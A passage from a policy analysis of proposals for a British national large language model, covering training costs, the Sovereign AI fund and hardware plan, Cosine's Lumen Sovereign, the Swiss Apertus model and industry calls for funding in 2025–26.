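The comparison is weakest on how long the asset lasts. Suppose that a training run costs $40 million to $100 million, the range the committee had received from Epoch, and that the model is worth using for two years. A reservoir might last fifty years. Keeping a model current for that long would take 25 training runs, at a total cost of $1 billion to $2.5 billion if prices stayed the same, or $20 million to $50 million a year. These figures exclude interest, staff and the computers that answer users' questions.

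A national LLM is most sensibly budgeted as a continuing expense, like a subscription, because officials would compare it with the newer models on their phones. That undermines the case for borrowing to pay for one. Defenders of a national model can reasonably call the assumed two-year life harsh. A model does not wear out, so one that can summarise a letter in 2024 can still do so in 2034, and officials could give it up-to-date rules with each question. The team that built it would also carry its skills and prepared data over to the next one. The $50 million a year is also a small sum for a government, equal at the time to about £40 million, or 0.3 per cent of the £13.9 billion that the science department was due to receive for 2025–26. These are good replies to anyone who says that Britain could not afford a model, but they do not make it a long-lived asset.

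The strongest argument for state control is that the alternatives are limited. A contract can oblige a supplier to give notice and hold its prices, but it cannot make an American company disobey an American export order. Regulation has a similar limit. If a water company in England collapses, a court can appoint an administrator to keep supplying water because the reservoirs and pipes are in England, but a British court could do little about a model on servers in Virginia. Using several suppliers protects a customer if one company fails, but a single order could stop them all if they are all American. Expertise did not protect Britain either. Its AI Security Institute (formerly the AI Safety Institute) had tested Fable 5 and Mythos 5 before their release, which is roughly what the AI Council had wanted its "proving ground" to do, but Britain still lost access along with everybody else in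 June 2026.

A copy of a capable model on British machines would have helped, and the state does not have to build a model to have one. A licence that allowed the government to hold and run the parameters would be enough, as would an open model. Copying a model costs almost nothing, so departments could keep one as a backup, provided they also had the chips to run it. Tarassenko told the Lords in June 2026 that Britain should not rely on Chinese open models. Ruling those out would narrow the choice considerably, but would still leave licensed models and open ones from friendlier countries.

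Public control also has a weakness, because governments can withdraw funding. One government promised the Edinburgh supercomputer and the next cancelled it within months of taking office, with no foreign supplier involved. A national model would need new funding every few years, and a chancellor could refuse it each time.

### Compute, data or the model

The comparison with infrastructure works better for the things an LLM needs. In September 2024 the government designated data centres as critical national infrastructure, the category that the AI Council had claimed for LLMs. Data centres have much in common with older members of that category. They are large and expensive, they need land and a grid connection, and the same building can serve a hospital, a university and a bank, whichever models they use. The chips go out of date in several years, but the building and its power supply last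 much longer. Lord Ranger suggested in the November debate that the energy needed for compute might also belong in the category.

Designated infrastructure can be privately owned. Private companies own most British data centres, as they do England's water network, and the state's role is to protect and oversee them. In June 2026 ministers were taking a bill through Parliament that would bring data centres under cyber security regulation. If the government had accepted the AI Council's phrase in full and put an LLM on the official list, a private company could still have owned the model. Designation would have strengthened the case for supervising the supplier without settling who should own the model.

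Health data has an even better claim to be infrastructure. Hospitals already rely on patients' records every day, and no supplier could sell Britain a replacement for the medical histories of 67 million people. Markham said in October that the records went back to 1948. They become more useful as they accumulate, whereas a model becomes less useful as it ages. Tarassenko told the House in November that the Sudlow review, published earlier that month, had urged the country to recognise national health data as part of its critical infrastructure. He wanted to go further by treating it as a "sovereign data asset". Lord Sarfraz has argued for sovereign data policies instead of sovereign AI because he thinks most countries will struggle to afford the compute.

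Unlike water, data is not used up when it is used, so any number of models can learn from the same scan. The main dangers are that somebody steals the records or that the government sells access too cheaply, so the records mostly need good security and good terms of sale. A state that secures both can let several developers train on the data and keep whichever model turns out best.

The model itself is a poor fit for the term "infrastructure", because it dates quickly, has many rivals and is easy to copy. Tarassenko's health models are a partial exception. They would age like any others, but nobody could make an equivalent without access to NHS records, so Britain could not buy one from abroad. Vallance's position on general-purpose models matches the evidence fairly well. In September 2025, according to Hansard (2025), he told the Lords that Britain needed partnerships "where necessary"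 to get access to existing models. He kept the word "infrastructure" for the hardware, data and skills that the country should develop at home.

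## The return of the idea, 2025 to 2026

The Labour government brought the word "sovereign" back into AI policy within nine months of the refusal, but applied it to companies and computers. In January 2025 Keir Starmer, the prime minister, announced the UK Government's *AI Opportunities Action Plan*. Its fifty recommendations came from Matt Clifford, a technology investor who had helped organise the Bletchley Park summit. Clifford wanted more public computing and a new unit, UK Sovereign AI, which would work with private firms to give Britain a stake in the most advanced AI. The plan also introduced "AI Growth Zones" to speed up data centre construction. The Tony Blair Institute soon warned in *Sovereignty, Security, Scale* that Britain was building too slowly to reach its target of six gigawatts by 2030. The plan did not include the study of a government LLM that the Lords committee had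 asked for.

### Shares, computers and chips

The £500 million Sovereign AI fund, which mostly buys shares, followed in April 2026. According to the fund's *Backing British AI Startups*, it offers young companies up to £10 million of investment on market terms. It can also provide fast-tracked visas, awards and contracts worth up to £10 million, and up to a million GPU-hours on public supercomputers (a GPU-hour is one chip working for one hour). Foundation models are one of its five priorities, alongside computing hardware, health, scientific discovery and safety. In November the fund and the British Business Bank invested in Fractile, a chip designer based in Bristol and London (Cabinet Office, *Sovereign AI and British Business Bank invest in British firm*, 2026).

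A shareholding is a poor substitute for the committee's model, because a small shareholder cannot tell a company to build what government departments need. It also gives limited protection against the foreign takeover that Girolami and Wooldridge feared. The National Security and Investment Act 2021 gives stronger protection, because it lets ministers block the sale of an AI company on security grounds.

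The £1.1 billion UK AI Hardware Plan, which the technology secretary, Liz Kendall, launched in June 2026, funds computers and chips. *UK Sovereign AI* (Hazell, 2026), from the Bristol centre that runs Isambard-AI, sets out the details. The largest item is a £750 million AI supercomputer, due in 2030, of which £400 million is for specialised chips. Within that, £150 million is an advance market commitment, a government promise to buy a product that does not yet exist if a company can make it to the required standard. The Vaccine Taskforce, which ministers chose as their precedent in 2023, worked in much the same way, and the plan now applies that approach to chips. Edinburgh is to get a separate £750 million supercomputer, two years after Labour cancelled the previous one.

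SC Media UK's *Breaking Down The UK Government's AI Sovereignty Plan* described a plan with the same total and the same £750 million for a supercomputer and chips, so the "sovereignty plan" is almost certainly the hardware plan under another name. It includes no national LLM, but it would largely meet the committee's other request, for computing that researchers and smaller firms could use, if they get fair access.

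### Who holds the policy, and whose models the state uses

DSIT had turned the committee down. Starmer's successor, Andy Burnham, abolished the department in July 2026 and made Kanishka Narayan the first AI minister to attend cabinet, according to Stanciuc's *Kanishka Narayan becomes the UK's first cabinet-level AI minister* (2026). Under the Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026), the Cabinet Office took over AI strategy, public-sector adoption and the AI Security Institute. A new AI taskforce there supports the prime minister.

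That puts the main decisions close to the centre of government, but the people who would carry them out are spread across departments. The Government Digital Service, which builds online public services, went to the culture department. The unit that screens foreign takeovers went to the business department. A commissioned model would need all three departments, and none has been told to produce one.

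Officials have kept using the kind of off-the-shelf model that the committee called too risky. In 2025 Humphrey, the civil service's set of AI tools, ran on models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and ministers signed cooperation agreements with all three companies. Hazell wrote in June 2026 that the public sector still relied heavily on American technology. He also reported that Oliver Ilott, then DSIT's director general for AI, wanted Britain to be the easiest country in which to deploy overseas models. Ilott's aim is compatible with buying British chips, but a British model would have to compete with the best American ones for every government contract.

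### Lumen Sovereign

The nearest thing to the committee's model came from Cosine, a London start-up that makes AI coding tools. On 8 June 2026 it announced Lumen Sovereign, which it called Britain's first fully sovereign frontier model. Cosine's *Building Lumen Sovereign* (2026) named 13 partners, including BAE Systems, Babcock, BT, HSBC, Lloyds, NatWest, the London Stock Exchange Group and the Alan Turing Institute. Vodafone's business arm joined in July, according to Mobile News' *Vodafone backs AI platform to keep government data off foreign systems*.

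These organisations signed memoranda of understanding to help define what the model should do and what security and governance it needs. Cosine did not announce that any of them had invested or promised to buy the model.

The state's contribution is more tangible. Tech.eu reported in *Cosine goes from benchmark leader to cornerstone of UK sovereign AI strategy* (2026) that the fund awarded Cosine 500,000 GPU-hours on Isambard-AI and secured an option to take part in the company's next funding round. Neither gave the government shares in Cosine or ownership of the model. Isambard-AI has 5,400 chips, so the allocation equals about four days of its full capacity. The award was still decisive for a company that had raised $8 million. In NVIDIA's *How the UK Is Turning Sovereign AI Ambition Into Action*, Cosine's chief executive, Alistair Pullen, said that access to Isambard "enables the project,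 full stop". He said Cosine already had the people and the data but had never had so much computing power.

Cosine plans to use about a third of the computing time for complex software engineering and the rest for work such as testing cyber defences, investigating suspected money laundering and coordinating clinical trials. Customers will be able to run the finished model on their own machines, including "air-gapped" ones with no connection to outside networks. This matters to defence companies, which are often not allowed to send their code to a foreign server.

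| | The committee's commissioned model | Lumen Sovereign |
|---|---|---|
| Intended users | Government and public bodies | Defence, finance, healthcare, infrastructure operators and government |
| Who sets the requirements | The government | Cosine, advised by its partners and the public |
| Rights over the model | The government holds a licence | Cosine controls the product and supplies it to customers |
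| Where it runs | Secure government systems | The customer's own systems, offline if necessary |
| Adaptation | Departments fine-tune smaller models for their work | Customers adapt it to their own field |
| Public support | A development contract, with no price set | 500,000 GPU-hours and an option to invest |

A department that bought Lumen Sovereign would get the secure operation the committee wanted, and nobody abroad could switch its copy off. But it would be buying what the committee called an off-the-shelf model, with the supplier choosing the training data and safeguards. It would also depend on a small company for the next version. The government could reduce both problems by becoming an early customer and writing its own standards into the contract, which would be much closer to commissioning a model.

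Cosine says it will take a "known-good" mixture-of-experts design and "upcycle" it to a larger size, but it does not name the original model or say whether it will reuse any trained parameters. A mixture-of-experts model contains many specialised sub-networks and uses only a few of them for each token, which reduces the computation needed. Upcycling usually means enlarging an already trained model, and Cosine also mentions "continual pre-training", which normally means training an existing model further.

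Cosine's previous product gives some reason to ask whether Lumen Sovereign was built on a foreign model. In *Lumen Outpost* (2026), the notes to a model it released in April, Cosine acknowledged building that model on Kimi-K2.6, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Lumen Sovereign may have a different origin, but a defence customer should want that origin stated in writing. If it does start from foreign parameters, British users could still run it indefinitely, but they would inherit another developer's decisions about data and possibly flaws that are hard to find. "Trained entirely on UK soil" would then describe only the later part of its training.

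The model was still in its design phase on 1 July, when Cosine asked the public for suggestions in *Shaping UK Sovereign AI* (2026). It hoped to finish by the end of the year. Cosine calls the model "planned" on its product page, *The Sovereign Frontier Model*, so no one can judge its performance or reliability yet.

### What a model costs now

In 2023 the committee had heard that renting the computing for one model might cost $40 million to $100 million. The cost now depends much more on the kind of model Britain wants. Jonathan Richard Schwarz, head of AI research at Thomson Reuters, said that with a billion dollars, training from scratch "might just produce something that is competitive", according to Imperial College London's *Imperial and Thomson Reuters pioneer technical approach*. Schwarz's team adapts open models, so he had an interest in making training from scratch look expensive.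 But Ian Hogarth had told the Lords to expect billion-dollar clusters, and a sum that size would exceed the whole Sovereign AI fund.

Switzerland took a cheaper route. In September 2025 the public universities EPFL and ETH Zurich, together with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre, released Apertus, an open model in versions of 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. They trained it on 15 trillion tokens using Alps, a public supercomputer with the same type of Nvidia chip as Isambard-AI.

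Renting the computing power for the larger version's final training run would cost roughly $13 million to $22 million. Training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter per token, so 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens need about 6.3 million billion billion operations. If each GPU performs 400 trillion a second, a realistic 40 per cent of its theoretical speed, the run takes about 4.4 million GPU-hours, at an assumed rent of $3 to $5 an hour. Staff, data preparation, experiments and failed runs would add a good deal, and may well cost more than the final run.

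Isambard-AI could do the same work in about five weeks using all its chips. Britain therefore already has a computer that could train a medium-sized national model, if ministers were willing to make researchers and start-ups wait. On these assumptions, Cosine's allocation is about a ninth of what the Swiss run would need, which helps explain why the company is enlarging an existing design.

Apertus performed respectably but did not rival the leading American models. On multilingual tests, its developers found that it came close to the best fully open models and matched or beat some whose makers had published only the parameters. They had also excluded from its training data websites whose owners objected to AI crawlers, a practice relevant to the Lords committee's concern about copyright. Swisscom, the largely state-owned telecoms company, offered the model to business customers, and researchers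 and developers can download it free. Free access does not ensure wide use, because an office that only wants the best summary of a document has little reason to choose Apertus over a stronger open model.

Britain has started with a small model. Researchers at University College London trained Caernarfon 3B, which *UK unveils Sovereign AI collaboration designed for its languages and public services* (2025) describes as the first LLM trained solely on British compute. It outperformed models more than twice its size in English, Irish, Welsh and Scottish Gaelic. Welsh and Gaelic speakers can make much the same case for a model of their own as Norway did, but their case is for a small, inexpensive one.

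### The arguments of autumn 2026

The shutdown of Anthropic's two newest models in June gave supporters of a British model a concrete example of the risk of relying on foreign AI. Hazell called it "the entire case for sovereign AI in a single event". In October George Williamson, head of the Alan Turing Institute, said Britain needed its own AI in case foreign systems were cut off (Stan, 2026, *UK can't rely on AI that could be switched off*).

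At the end of September, executives from Cosine, BT, PA Consulting, Leonardo and other firms wrote to Burnham and Narayan asking for much more money, at least £20 billion over five years. *UK tech execs call for £20 billion investment in sovereign AI* (Woollacott, 2026) reported that they wanted public investment, co-investment and guaranteed government orders to pay for computing, power, data centres and networks. They also wanted backing for British-led models and faster procurement. They argued that countries without such capabilities "risk becoming dependent on decisions, infrastructure and operating conditions elsewhere".

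The letter raises the committee's old concern about dependence, but at a far higher price. Spread evenly over five years, £20 billion is £4 billion a year, almost 30 per cent of what the science department was due to receive in 2025–26. Much of the money would go to companies like those that signed the letter, and most of the items on its list would be useful whoever made the models. The letter is therefore better evidence that industry wants public contracts than that the UK needs a national LLM.

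UKAI, a trade body for more than 270 AI businesses, asked for a single plan. Before the autumn budget it warned that Britain could become a "vassal state", citing geopolitical uncertainty and recent cloud outages (Woollacott, 2026, *'Britain risks becoming a vassal state' without bold AI sovereignty plans*). The government had promised the Sovereign AI programme another £60 million the week before. The outages are a good reason to spread services over several sites and suppliers, but a weak argument for a British model, since a British data centre can fail too. Tim Flagg, UKAI's chief executive, told BusinessCloud that the issue was "real control" and no longer "owning everything end to end", which is a milder definition of sovereignty than UKAI's warning suggests.

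The Council for Science and Technology, which advises the government, also wanted an AI sovereignty plan and warned that without one Britain risked becoming a "high-value AI customer", as Daws (2026) reported in *Council for Science and Technology urges UK AI sovereignty plan*. Its remedies included skills, data and trusted access to leading models, according to EconoTimes' *Council for Science and Technology Urges UK AI Sovereignty Plan* (2026). A country can secure access to a model without building one, so this advice supports a sovereignty policy more clearly than a sovereign LLM.

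The Swiss example suggests that a medium-sized British open model, trained on public computers, would cost far less than the £20 billion that industry wanted. Departments could keep their own copies, and other developers could inspect and improve it. The University of Cambridge's *Navigating AI Sovereignty* (2025) recommended that Britain connect open-source model development with public computing and adoption by institutions.

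Critics can reply that a medium-sized model insures Britain against the wrong loss, because the state would be paying for another substitute where it already has several, while the shortage at the frontier would remain. Allas (2026) makes the economic case for this caution in *AI and sovereignty*. She cites a McKinsey finding that three-quarters of the trade concentrated among a few suppliers has alternative supplier countries, and asks which uses make sovereignty "worth paying for".

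That is a stronger objection than the 2024 refusal, because it holds even if the model is cheap. It is weakest in defence and intelligence, where officials may not trust a Chinese model and may not be able to use an American service over the internet. A British model of known origin would be worth having there even if it were somewhat less capable. Training the model would also give Britain a team able to check other people's models and build the next one. For drafting council letters, it is hard to see what a British model would add to a good open model running on a British server.

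The shortage at the frontier remains. *Locked in*, a November paper from the centre-left think tank IPPR, noted that the United States had also asked AI companies to hold back new models from Britain's AI Security Institute. If that became normal, Britain would lose some of the influence that testing was supposed to bring. IPPR thought Britain was unlikely to control an essential part of the supply chain alone, and recommended pooling capabilities with other middle powers. Neil Lawrence had suggested something similar to the Lords in 2023, with Canada as the first partner. A shared programme could afford a larger model than Britain could alone, but its members would have to agree on who pays, who hosts it and who gets priority when computing time is short.
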